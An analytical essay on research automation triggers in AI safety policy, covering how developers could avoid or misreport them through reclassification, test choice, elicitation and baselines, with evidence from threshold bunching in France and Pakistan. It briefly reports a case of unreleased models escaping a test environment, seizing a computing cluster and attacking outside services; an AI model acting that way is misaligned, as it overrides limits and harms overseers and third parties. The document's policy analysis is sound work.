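# How AI developers could avoid legal triggers based on research automation, and which metrics resist it

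## What a research automation trigger is and where such triggers exist

A research automation trigger is a rule that imposes obligations on an AI developer once AI systems carry out or speed up the developer's AI research beyond a stated level. The obligations could range from publishing a report to halting a training run. Today such triggers exist mainly in the voluntary safety policies of the companies that build the most capable models, though in 2026 legislators and company leaders began to propose versions with legal force. If exceeding the level would be very burdensome, a developer has a reason to stay below it, or at least to appear to. How easily it can do so depends a good deal on the rule's wording.

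### The work that AI is taking over

AI research automation is the use of AI systems for any part of the research loop at an AI company, from writing code to choosing what to study. The loop starts with an idea, for instance that a change in the training data will make a model better at mathematics. The team designs an experiment to test it, choosing what to vary, what to hold fixed and how much computing time to spend. Engineers write the code, launch the run and fix whatever breaks. The team then analyses the results and decides whether to include the change in the next large model.

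AI has advanced further in some parts of the research loop than in others. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, divides the necessary abilities into software engineering and "research taste", the judgement of which experiments are worth trying. For engineering, IFP cites measurements showing that the longest tasks models can complete, measured by the time a human would need, double in length roughly every seven months. The evidence on taste is thinner. In one open-ended project on an AI safety problem, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar period of five to seven days.

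The share of research work that AI does is different from how much it speeds up research. Suppose coding fills 60% of a team's time and AI takes over all of it, instantly. The other 40% takes as long as before, so the team can get through at most 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as much work. The gain is smaller if the team was waiting for chips rather than code. A company could therefore meet a trigger based on the share of work AI does without meeting one based on the speed of progress.

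In August 2026 it was still unclear whether automation had sped up progress at all. IFP notes that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks model performance, saw no recent acceleration in its own benchmarking that month. By November the evidence was stronger. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026), and its researchers credited much of the gain to AI itself. Outsiders cannot check most of the grounds for this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

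### Why policymakers might attach duties to it

IFP describes two ways automated research could cause harm. It could bring dangerous capabilities forward, perhaps by years, leaving less time to build defences. It could also remove the people who would otherwise notice that something had gone wrong. IFP worries that attackers could gain new biological or cyber capabilities before defenders can respond, and that companies' internal models could become far more capable than anything the public can use. IFP also worries about loss of control, and cites a case from July 2026 in which unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services.

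Those models were unreleased, which matters for the design of a rule because many safety obligations begin when a company offers a model to the public. A model used mainly to help build its successor may serve that purpose entirely through internal deployment, meaning the developer's own use of it, in which case an obligation that begins at release would come too late. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a further reason to look at the research process itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that companies must slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention has time to keep up.

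IFP is fairly open about the gaps in the case. Full automation might only sustain the current trend. Good data could run short, or gains on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, might not carry over to messier work.

### The four parts of a trigger

Any trigger of this kind has four parts, and each of them gives a developer something to work on.

A research automation trigger uses a measured quantity and a threshold, which is the value at which an obligation begins. The quantity might be the share of research tasks that AI completes, the rate at which models improve, or a score on a test of research ability.

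A trigger's definitions also determine what counts toward the quantity it measures, such as whether repairing a data pipeline is AI research, or whether a task is automated if a person glances at the result before approving it. Two honest companies could interpret these cases differently and report very different figures for the same work.

A trigger also needs a unit, which is the thing the rule applies to. The unit could be a single model, a company, or a company together with its affiliates (entities that control it, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it).

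The remaining part, the determination, specifies who decides that the company has met the threshold and as of what date. A company that judges its own released models twice a year is in a very different position from one whose regulator can examine any model on any day.

### Company thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, contains a detailed example. Anthropic treats its threshold for automated research as met if it determines that its models could replace its entire staff of research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, by which it means within a factor of five. It also treats the threshold as met if it determines that there has been a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress for reasons that probably relate to automation.

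The acceleration condition is met only if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress in AI's overall capabilities. Anthropic compares that rate with two baselines: the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that a continuing trend would probably bring still more acceleration.

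"Double" here means making two normal years of progress in one. AI progress multiplies, so this is more than twice a normal year's gain. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. A year at double the rate therefore brings a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, rather than 2 × 9 = 18. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily be enough, since twice the input need not produce twice the progress. A large contribution from AI would also not be enough if it only offset a slowdown from other causes and left the overall pace unchanged.

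The duties that follow are milder than the word "threshold" might suggest. Anthropic plans to:

- fund ambitious "moonshot" research into security;
- keep and analyse logs of all critical development work;
- assess its models' alignment systematically;
- build an internal team or method that finds more weaknesses in its safeguards than its public bug bounty does;
- publish risk reports on all this, with outside review.

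According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic's commitment at this threshold is to pursue the relevant goals in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic calls the roadmap's goals public goals rather than hard commitments. It reached one of them, the bug bounty goal, on 6 October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

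The same policy contains a much tougher standard, under which a developer past the threshold should make a strong argument that thieves, insiders and the models themselves are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic recommends this standard for the whole industry and does not promise to meet it alone. It commits to delaying development only in certain competitive situations, for example when it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparable model. Outside review, however, is mandatory when a risk report covers a model past the threshold and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need.

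Anthropic now considers the threshold met. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company described AI's boost to its research as significant but short of a doubling. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version stated this with less confidence, and that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models of mid-July had already crossed what METR calls an early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amendment to its stock market prospectus. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, recounts that the company based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

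One day earlier, Anthropic had published a safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, stating that it did not believe the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a model and the other is about the company's research as a whole. Anthropic's wording makes outside review mandatory when a *model* crosses the threshold. If that wording is read literally, a company could cross the threshold as an organisation without triggering the duty, as long as none of its models had crossed it. Anthropic's broader plan includes outside review anyway, but a legislator copying the wording might want to close the gap.

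OpenAI and Google DeepMind have comparable thresholds. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels for "AI self-improvement". A model reaches the "High" level when its effect, relative to 2024, equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The "Critical" level requires either a superhuman research agent or a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one level for models that have pushed AI progress well above historical rates, and another for models that could do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Such policies can change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its own between February and July 2026, so the 2025 wording is a better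 guide to a company's approach than to its current obligations.

All three companies, then, combine a test of substitution with a test of speed. All three also wrote their own thresholds.

### Laws and bills

No law in force appears to base obligations on how much AI automates research. The American laws and bills closest to the subject mostly use other quantities. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives the effective dates for California and New York.

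| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | What brings a developer or an event under it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Computing used in training; annual revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties; safety incidents |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Enacted, effective 1 January 2027 | Frontier models and annual revenue above $500 million; safety incidents |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Bill | Computing used in training; revenue and AI spending for the higher tiers; safety incidents |
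| AI Incident Reporting Act (federal) | House bill dated June 2026 | Thresholds that the Secretary of Commerce would set; then a list of incidents and capabilities |

The FRONTIER Act's starting point is a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties of the same kind, and the summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, as targets of that provision. Measures of computing, revenue and spending identify large developers well but reveal almost nothing about who does the research. Two companies with identical budgets would owe the same duties even if human scientists did the research at one and AI agents did most of it at the other.

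The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, comes closest to a research automation trigger. It would require developers to report several kinds of events to the Secretary of Commerce, including evidence that a model, "when unprompted", has shown the ability to materially accelerate or automate AI research. The duty would apply only if the developer knows or reasonably believes that the consequences for national security or public safety could be serious. The provision sets no numerical threshold for "materially", and the developer would be the first to judge what the word covers.

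### Proposals to slow automated research

Other proposals would go beyond reporting. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a coordinated, verifiable way for developers to slow down or pause if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage, as described in The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. The following month more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They argued that companies were close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that having the option to slow down was a good response.

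IFP found that the letter gave too little justification and that its request was vague enough to fit many policies, so it proposed a more precise version. Policymakers would specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them after careful analysis. A developer that exceeded a threshold would face incentives to move computing power and skilled people away from those activities. These resources could go towards spreading existing AI more widely, through new applications and more capacity to run current models. They could also go towards making further automation safer, through research on improving the models or strengthening society's defences.

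Part of the appeal is political. People disagree about pacing partly because they disagree about how far automation will go, and those who expect it to stall give up little by agreeing to a threshold they think developers will never reach. IFP also argues that progress under such a system could still be much faster than today's. But the remedy depends as heavily as the trigger on how research is classified. A team that makes models more reliable may be doing safety research, capability research or both, and a company under pressure to move resources would have an incentive to choose whichever label suited it.

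In November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One is "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", the process in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. Developers would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) puts the proposed legal wait at 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days that Anthropic has adopted voluntarily. Anthropic's wait exempts safety and security work. Amodei called Anthropic's wait an experiment that may grow longer, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) found two weeks so inadequate that he was nearly speechless.

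The wait, whatever its length, is unusual because a jump in a model's capability triggers it, and it then restricts automated research. Applying it doesn't require measuring how much of the research AI already does, but someone must still decide which models advance the frontier and which projects aim to improve future ones. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, so more detail may follow soon.

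### Goodhart's law, avoidance and misreporting

Most of the figures in this debate come from companies that lose little by reporting high ones. A legal trigger that imposed heavy duties at high figures would give companies a reason to keep them low. Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once authorities use them for control. Goodhart's law, as people now use the term, holds that a measure becomes less informative once people are rewarded or penalised on it. Suppose the share of code that AI writes is now a fair sign of how far a company has automated its research, and a law then attaches heavy duties to a share of 80%. Engineers start rewriting a few lines in each file so that the file counts as human work. The share drops to 79% although the research is as automated as before, and the regulator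 can no longer rely on the share to judge automation.

The company in this example may have broken no rule. Avoidance means arranging real activity, or its classification, within the rules so that a threshold is not met. Misreporting means giving false or misleading figures for the same purpose, as the company would if its logs showed 85% and it reported 79%. The line between the two depends on how the law is drafted. If the law had defined human-written code as code that a person wrote from scratch, counting the lightly edited files as human-written would have been misreporting. Avoidance can also be hard to separate from the response the law was meant to produce, because a company that really does hand decisions back to its researchers to stay under a threshold may be doing what the legislators hoped for.

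An auditor with access to the logs can catch misreporting, and penalties can deter it. Avoidance can pass an honest audit because every figure is accurate, so the rule itself has to change. It could measure a different quantity, use a tighter definition, cover a wider unit, or have someone other than the developer decide whether the trigger has been met.

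## When avoiding a trigger pays

A company will make the effort to stay under a threshold only if the obligations above it would cost more. A simple model with invented numbers can still show which companies have a reason to understate their automation, and how much difference larger penalties or better records would make. "Understating" here covers both avoidance and misreporting.

### A model of the decision

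Suppose a law measures automation on a scale from 0 to 100, for instance as the share of research tasks that AI completes. A firm's true value is *a* and the threshold is *T*. A firm that reports *T* or more owes obligations costing *C* a year. Because all of *C* falls due at once, the threshold is a notch, and a single extra point can cost a great deal. (Under a graded obligation the cost would rise gradually.)

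A firm above the threshold can escape *C* by understating its automation by *s* = *a* − *T* points, plus a hair to get under the line. Producing the lower figure costs *ks*²/2, where *k* reflects how hard the figure is to shift. The cost grows with the square of *s* because the first few points are easy to find, in borderline tasks that a firm can classify either way. Later points require it to relabel work that is plainly automated, or to reorganise whole teams. The firm also faces an expected penalty *pF*, the probability of being caught multiplied by the loss if that happens. It understates when

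*k*(*a* − *T*)²/2 + *pF* < *C*

Suppose the threshold is 50, the obligations cost $400 million a year, *k* is $2 million and the expected penalty is $100 million. A firm whose true value is 55 must understate it by 5 points, at a cost of $25 million. The expected penalty brings the total to $125 million, far less than $400 million. At a true value of 67, the total is $389 million, so understating is still slightly cheaper. At 68 it is $424 million, and the firm does better to report honestly and accept the obligations.

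The range ends at *T* + √(2(*C* − *pF*)/*k*), which here is 50 + √300, or about 67. Every firm in that range reports just under 50, so a regulator would see a cluster of firms there and none between 50 and 67.

| Change to the example | Highest true value at which understating pays |
|---|---|
| None | 67 |
| Expected penalty of zero | 70 |
| Expected penalty of $300 million | 60 |
| Expected penalty of $400 million | 50 (understating never pays) |
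| Figures four times as costly to shift (*k* = $8 million) | 59 |
| Obligations of $800 million | 76 |

Moderate penalties have little effect in this model. Raising the expected penalty from zero to $300 million shortens the range by ten points, and adding another $100 million removes the remaining ten. A firm that avoids the trigger while staying within the rules faces an expected penalty of roughly zero, so it has the full range up to 70.

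The model leaves out several factors. A larger gap between the true and reported figures is probably easier to spot, which would shorten the range. A firm may not know its own true value precisely. The true value also changes over time. If it rises by two points a month, the firm passes from 50 to 67 in under nine months, after which it no longer gains by understating. The firm has then only delayed its obligations, though nine months is a long time if the law was meant to catch a sudden acceleration.

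### Evidence from French firms

Economists test for this kind of behaviour by looking for bunching, an excess of firms reporting values just below a threshold. They count the firms at each value, set aside the values near the threshold, and fit a smooth curve to the rest. The curve estimates the distribution without the threshold, so the excess of firms over the curve just below the threshold measures the bunching. Just above the threshold, the counts should fall short of the curve. The point where they rejoin it identifies the marginal firm, for which moving below the threshold and staying put cost the same. In the example, that firm is at 67. An economist who knew *k* and *pF* could use that value to calculate the cost of the obligations.

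The best-known case is a French threshold at 50 employees. A firm that reaches it must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee, introduce profit-sharing, and send the labour administration monthly details of its employment contracts. Large redundancies also become more expensive.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied the tax returns of French firms from 1995 to 2007, focusing on manufacturing. The number of firms at each size normally falls along a straight line when plotted on logarithmic scales. In France, the line bulges just before 50 employees, dips just after, and then continues at a lower level. Among firms with exactly 49 employees, 12% stayed at that size for two years running, compared with 4% at 47 and 2% at 52.

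Garicano and colleagues estimated from the shape of the break that the obligations were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour, and that firms which would otherwise have had up to about 59 employees were staying at 49. The total cost jumped by only about a fifth of one worker's annual wage at the 50th employee, and had reached roughly €14,000 a year by the 59th. If firms respond this visibly to such small costs, a developer is likely to take a notch worth hundreds of millions of dollars very seriously.

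Many of the French firms seem to have under-reported their headcount rather than stayed small. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) rebuilt each firm's headcount from payroll records, using the same definition as the tax form. The spike at 49 disappeared in the rebuilt figures. About 50% of firms just below the threshold and about 70% of those just above it had declared fewer workers than they had. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on, a pattern that carelessness would not produce. The firms that under-reported kept growing about as fast as the others.

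A false headcount on the tax form had no direct effect on the firm's tax bill and could not lead to a tax penalty, whereas mistakes in payroll declarations could bring heavy fines. In the model's terms, *k* and *pF* were both close to zero for the tax form. The false figure also helped firms avoid the legal duties. Those duties depended on a different and more complicated count, but outsiders could not see it, so unions and staff relied on the declared one. The share of firms with a works council the following year jumped from around 25% to 60% once the *declared* headcount passed 49, but barely moved when the real headcount passed the same point.

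Garicano and colleagues had doubted that misreporting mattered much. They pointed to fines and prison sentences, and to 2,190 inspectors, about one for every hundred firms with ten or more employees. They also found that investment per worker rose just below the threshold, as it would if firms were buying machines instead of hiring. But a false headcount could produce the same pattern. A firm with 52 workers that declares 49 appears to invest 6% more per worker even if its investment hasn't changed.

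Askenazy and colleagues have the better evidence on the spike, because they measured the same quantity in a source that is hard to falsify. Their evidence does not refute the whole estimate by Garicano and colleagues, which rests mainly on the lower line beyond 50 employees and is about the same with payroll data.

The disagreement matters for AI because a threshold slows automated research if developers hold back to stay under it, but not if they only change their figures.

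### Who responds to a notch

Not everyone who would gain from moving below a notch does so. *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012) used the records of all personal income tax filers in Pakistan from 2006 to 2008. Each tax bracket there applied its own rate to a person's whole income, so crossing into a higher bracket could leave someone worse off. If the rate rises from 5% to 10% above an income of 100,000 rupees, a person earning 100,000 keeps 95,000, while someone earning slightly more keeps only about 90,000. That second person would have to earn about 105,600 to keep 95,000, so nobody should choose an income between 100,000 and 105,600.

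Kleven and Waseem found that about 90% of wage earners and 50% to 80% of the self-employed in these ranges had not responded. Experienced filers and those who seemed more sophisticated made this mistake less often, which suggests that many of the others did not understand the rules. A leading AI developer's lawyers will read the threshold before it takes effect, so its response will probably be stronger than those seen in France and Pakistan.

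Another Pakistani rule resembles a research automation trigger more closely. People were taxed at the higher rates for the self-employed if self-employment provided more than half of their income. Kleven and Waseem found more people than expected just below 50% and fewer just above. They took this as evidence that taxpayers were shifting income from one category to the other. If a law applied when AI did more than half of a company's research, the company could shift work between categories in the same way, and the boundary between human and AI work is much less clear than the one between wages and business income.

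Regulators could not use bunching to detect trigger avoidance among leading AI developers, because there are too few developers to form a distribution. They could instead track how each company's reports change over time. A developer deserves a closer look if it reports 49% for several periods in a row while its spending on computing and the abilities of its models keep rising.

### Timing first, real changes last

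Joel Slemrod, an American economist, ranked responses to taxation by how readily people make them, drawing largely on evidence from the US tax changes of the 1980s. People most readily change the timing of transactions. For example, investors rushed to sell shares in late 1986, before a higher tax rate on capital gains took effect. Changes to accounting and financial arrangements come next, as when businesses changed their legal form to be taxed differently. People least readily change real decisions, such as how much to work or save.

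Slemrod's ordering predicts that a developer facing a research automation trigger will first change the timing of events. It might run a required test before a planned upgrade or put off a formal determination until the next reporting period. If that is not enough, it will reclassify work, perhaps by counting a task as human because a researcher approved the result, or by moving a project to an affiliate. It will hand research back to people only after that. Each route has its own *k*, and the last is likely to be by far the most expensive, since automated research may be the developer's main advantage over its rivals.

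Delaying a test works only temporarily when the measured quantity keeps rising, because the test will eventually produce a higher result. This tactic therefore suits a developer that needs only a few months, for example to finish a training run or release a product before the obligations begin.

Slemrod's ordering also depends on which easy responses the law leaves open. Pakistani employers reported their workers' wages to the tax authority separately, which made false figures harder to submit. Kleven and Waseem estimated that about two-thirds of the response among wage earners was real. French firms that could not or would not falsify their headcount could lengthen working hours, employ more highly skilled staff or split into smaller entities, according to *Why small isn't always beautiful*, a Microeconomic Insights summary of the research by Garicano and colleagues. A developer in a similar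 position might automate more deeply in work that the definition omits.

### What crossing could cost a leading developer

No research automation trigger is in force, so any value for *C* is a guess. *C* is fairly low under the companies' own policies. A law that moved computing power and staff out of the riskiest research, as IFP proposes, could make *C* far higher for a leading developer.

Much of that loss would come from delay. At the ninefold yearly gain in Anthropic's example, a company that stopped completely for 90 days would forgo about a 1.7-fold gain. At double that rate, or 81-fold a year, it would forgo about a 3-fold gain. The legal wait that Amodei has proposed would set a company back less, because it would restrict only the use of a new model to improve the next one. But a pause of any given length would set a company back more the faster automation has made it. *C* then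 rises with *a*, and highly automated companies would benefit from understating over a wider range than the simple model suggests.

Security spending is easier to budget for than ground lost to rivals, and the company recovers part of it because the same measures protect its models from theft. How much ground a developer loses depends on whom the law covers. If every competitor had to slow down at the same point, a developer might lose little by crossing the threshold. But if it crossed first and its rivals stayed just below, or claimed to, it alone would be delayed while they caught up. Each company's incentive to understate its research automation therefore depends partly on what it expects its rivals to report.

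A recent case suggests how much government attention can cost a developer. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which were not restored until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order applied to particular models and was not triggered by a measured level of automated research, but it kept Anthropic's best products off the market for nearly three weeks. If a product line brought in $50 billion a year, three weeks of its sales would be worth almost $3 billion. The loss would be smaller if some customers stayed on older models, but it could still be many times the $400 million in the example.

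The episode may also make companies wary of reporting high figures even where those figures trigger no legal duty. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking automated research and notes that developers would collect most of the data themselves. It warns that companies could understate their automation for fear of government intervention. A company with that fear has a reason to understate its figures whenever it believes officials will read them, even without a legal threshold.

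### Reasons to report a high figure

So far, though, developers have mostly advertised their automation. Chan and colleagues cite Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who expects an automated AI researcher by 2028, and Amodei's remark that some of the best engineers he has met now hand almost all their coding to AI. Alphabet told investors that AI generates half of the new code at Google, and Anthropic publishes its own figures. These companies sell coding tools, so automating their own work demonstrates their product. It also helps persuade investors that progress will continue and recruits that they will have the best tools.

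One metric that Chan and colleagues propose compares AI working alone with teams of people and AI, and a company could have reasons to dislike either result. The result could undermine the marketing of AI agents if the teams do much better, or alarm the public about unemployment or uncontrolled progress if AI does better alone. Researchers surveyed about important decisions may also play down AI's part to protect their reputations, even while their employer is promoting it.

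Securities law limits exaggeration. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced settlements with the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions over false claims about their use of AI. A company selling shares to the public can be liable for leaving out facts that investors need, so a misleadingly low figure is risky too.

The model can include these rewards. Suppose each point on the reported figure is worth $10 million a year to a company in investment, sales and recruitment. Understating by 13 points would then cost the company $130 million, in addition to $169 million for producing the lower figure and the $100 million expected penalty. The total of $399 million is just below the cost of the obligations, so the range in which understating pays ends at about 63 instead of 67.

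A company well below the threshold would rather exaggerate. Its best choice is to add 5 points, which brings in $50 million and costs $25 million to produce, so it gains only if the expected penalty for exaggerating is under $25 million. A company close to the threshold would exaggerate only as far as it could without reaching it. A company just above the threshold understates, because the obligations outweigh the rewards. A company far above the threshold cannot get under it at a reasonable cost. Since it owes the obligations anyway, it might as well benefit from the publicity.

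Anthropic's recent conduct is consistent with this, though it is only one case. In November the company told prospective investors that it had met its own threshold for automated research. The consequences of meeting the threshold were mild, and Anthropic had largely designed them itself. Its disclosure duties and its own view of the evidence could also explain the decision. A law that attached a long delay to the same finding would give the company a strong reason to re-examine the borderline evidence.

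### Different figures for different audiences

The rewards for reporting a high figure discourage companies from understating it only if investors and regulators see the same number. If a company can give investors one figure and the regulator another, it keeps the $10 million a point and also avoids the obligations, so the range again ends at 67. French firms did something similar when they reported an accurate headcount to the payroll authorities but 49 employees on their tax forms.

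Confidential reporting makes this easier. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop confidential channels for several automation metrics, possibly publishing only industry-wide totals. Confidentiality is reasonable because figures on computing use can reveal a company's strategy to its rivals, but it also prevents investors, journalists and employees from comparing the filing with the company's public statements. Legitimate redaction can also create differences between confidential and public accounts, as it did between the two versions of Anthropic's August risk report.

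Contradictory figures are dangerous for a company because anyone who compares them can use each as evidence against the other. A careful company would instead choose two figures that are both true and would pass an honest audit. It could tell investors that AI writes 90% of its code, and tell the regulator that AI completes 45% of its research tasks without human approval. To prevent this selective reporting, a law could require the developer to use the regulator's definition whenever it publishes an automation figure, or to file an explanation of the difference.

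## Shaping the measurement: tests, surveys and baselines

A developer can also lower its automation figure without moving any work or reinterpreting any definition, because it usually does the measuring itself. It chooses the tests, how much effort to put into them, what to compare the model with, and how to handle a result that looks too high. Most of these choices could be defended on technical grounds, so deliberate shaping is hard to prove. The best evidence on how much these choices matter comes from Anthropic, which has published much of its method and let outsiders examine some of the rest.

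### Which tests to run

Companies mostly use tests of research ability to rule a capability out. If a model fails at tasks that any research engineer can do, it presumably can't replace research engineers. A pass shows much less, since the model may still lack skills that the test leaves out, such as choosing which project to spend the next month on. Hard tests therefore suit a developer that wants a finding of low capability, because it can cite a failure as evidence and dismiss a pass as inconclusive.

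Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covered Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. The model reached or came close to the maximum score on most tasks in one internal machine-learning set. For another set, based on work that Anthropic's researchers had done, the designer had judged that a model scoring under 0.6 was clearly not equal to an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. Anthropic reported this openly but still concluded from other evidence that the model was far from automating research, so passing 0.6 only removed one argument for a low finding. If a law worked the same way, a developer whose model passed every test could still report being below the threshold.

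By July the tests had lost nearly all their value. Anthropic noted in the system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety document released with the model) that the model beat the top human thresholds on all but two of the tasks, and that the company's determination no longer relied on the tests.

When old tests stop being useful, the developer writes new ones and again chooses what to measure and how. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, describes CoBench, a test Anthropic introduced in August. It measures how many of the company's past technical problems a model can trace to their cause. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. An unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%, up from 50.3% for Mythos 5, the strongest model Anthropic had released.

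Anthropic had removed the problems that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, could solve reliably. Suppose it removed 100 of 200 problems. A model that solves those 100 and 62.8% of the rest has solved 81.4% of the original set, which looks much closer to the 85% line. Anthropic may well have set the line with the filter in mind, but a regulator who saw only the score and the line could not tell whether it had. The choice of measure also matters. On Anthropic's general scale of model capability, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress.

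OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also chosen their own tests. In its GPT-5 system card of August 2025, OpenAI placed the model below its "High" level for self-improvement. One of the tests used 20 problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. These problems were hard even for the company's own staff, so low scores on them are unsurprising. Google DeepMind used RE-Bench to assess Gemini 2.5 Pro that year. RE-Bench is a set of research engineering tasks for which METR had collected results from human experts. A developer has less room to adjust a test that an outside body has built, though it still decides how to run it.

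### How hard to try

Elicitation is the effort put into getting a model's best performance on a test through prompts, tools and computing time. Less elicitation almost always means a lower score.

One of Anthropic's tests asks the model to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on an AI chip. Anthropic treats a 200-fold speed-up as equal to 8 hours of human work and a 300-fold speed-up as equal to 40 hours. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, reports that Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with the standard scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts, and a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental scaffold. The tester's choice of scaffold therefore determined whether the same model fell short of the 8-hour mark or passed the 40-hour mark.

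Under-elicitation can also be accidental. While preparing the same card, Anthropic found a bug that had limited some models to 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), though they could handle a million. It reran the tests for Opus 4.6, and its earlier findings did not change. The update log of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026) still includes a 2024 admission that some tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. An outsider who saw only the scores would not have known that anything was missing.

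Of the ways to lower a test score, a small computing budget is perhaps the easiest to defend, because every test needs a limit. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of how Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 for biological risk, puts the cost of a million tokens at $50. That would pay for 12 to 20 minutes of a relevant scientist's time, at $150 to $250 an hour. The review recommends a larger budget, or at least results showing how the score changes as the budget grows. Such results would also be useful for research automation, because a score that is still rising at the largest budget tested reflects the budget as much as the model.

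A company has strong commercial reasons to get the most from its models in daily work. Anthropic described itself as "strongly incentivized" to have its models substitute for its technical staff as far as possible, in a passage from the August risk report quoted in the discussion of *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. So a developer is unlikely to hold its models back everywhere. It could lose less of their value by letting its engineers use the best scaffold while its testers use an old one.

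### What to compare the model with

The choice of human baseline can change a result substantially. Models can match an entry-level researcher more easily than a senior one, so using a senior baseline delays the finding that a model can replace researchers. In February, Anthropic asked its staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. In April and July, it put more weight on its view that the new models were not close to replacing its researchers, "especially relatively senior ones". The later comparison is closer to the wording of the policy, since the formal threshold refers to the entire research staff, but the earlier one gave more warning.

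The starting point of a task is another baseline. In one test, a model has to speed up the training of a small language model. Opus 5 achieved a speed-up of about 69-fold from the original code, and about 14-fold in a harder version of the test that started from code someone had already optimised.

Measures of speed need a baseline period. Anthropic scores its models on a single capability scale, adapted from Epoch AI's index, and plots the scores over time. It then fits one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and divides the later slope by the earlier. For Mythos Preview, the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models was used as the breakpoint between the lines. If a law applied from a ratio of 2, the choice of breakpoint would have decided whether it covered this case. Anthropic published the whole range and warned that few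 tests were hard enough to place the new model precisely.

Anthropic then had to decide how much of the bend in the curve AI had caused, because its threshold covers only acceleration that automation helps to explain. The company interviewed the people behind the main advances and concluded that AI had not helped them much. It called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was least able to support in public, because the advances were secret. It gave outside reviewers some additional detail.

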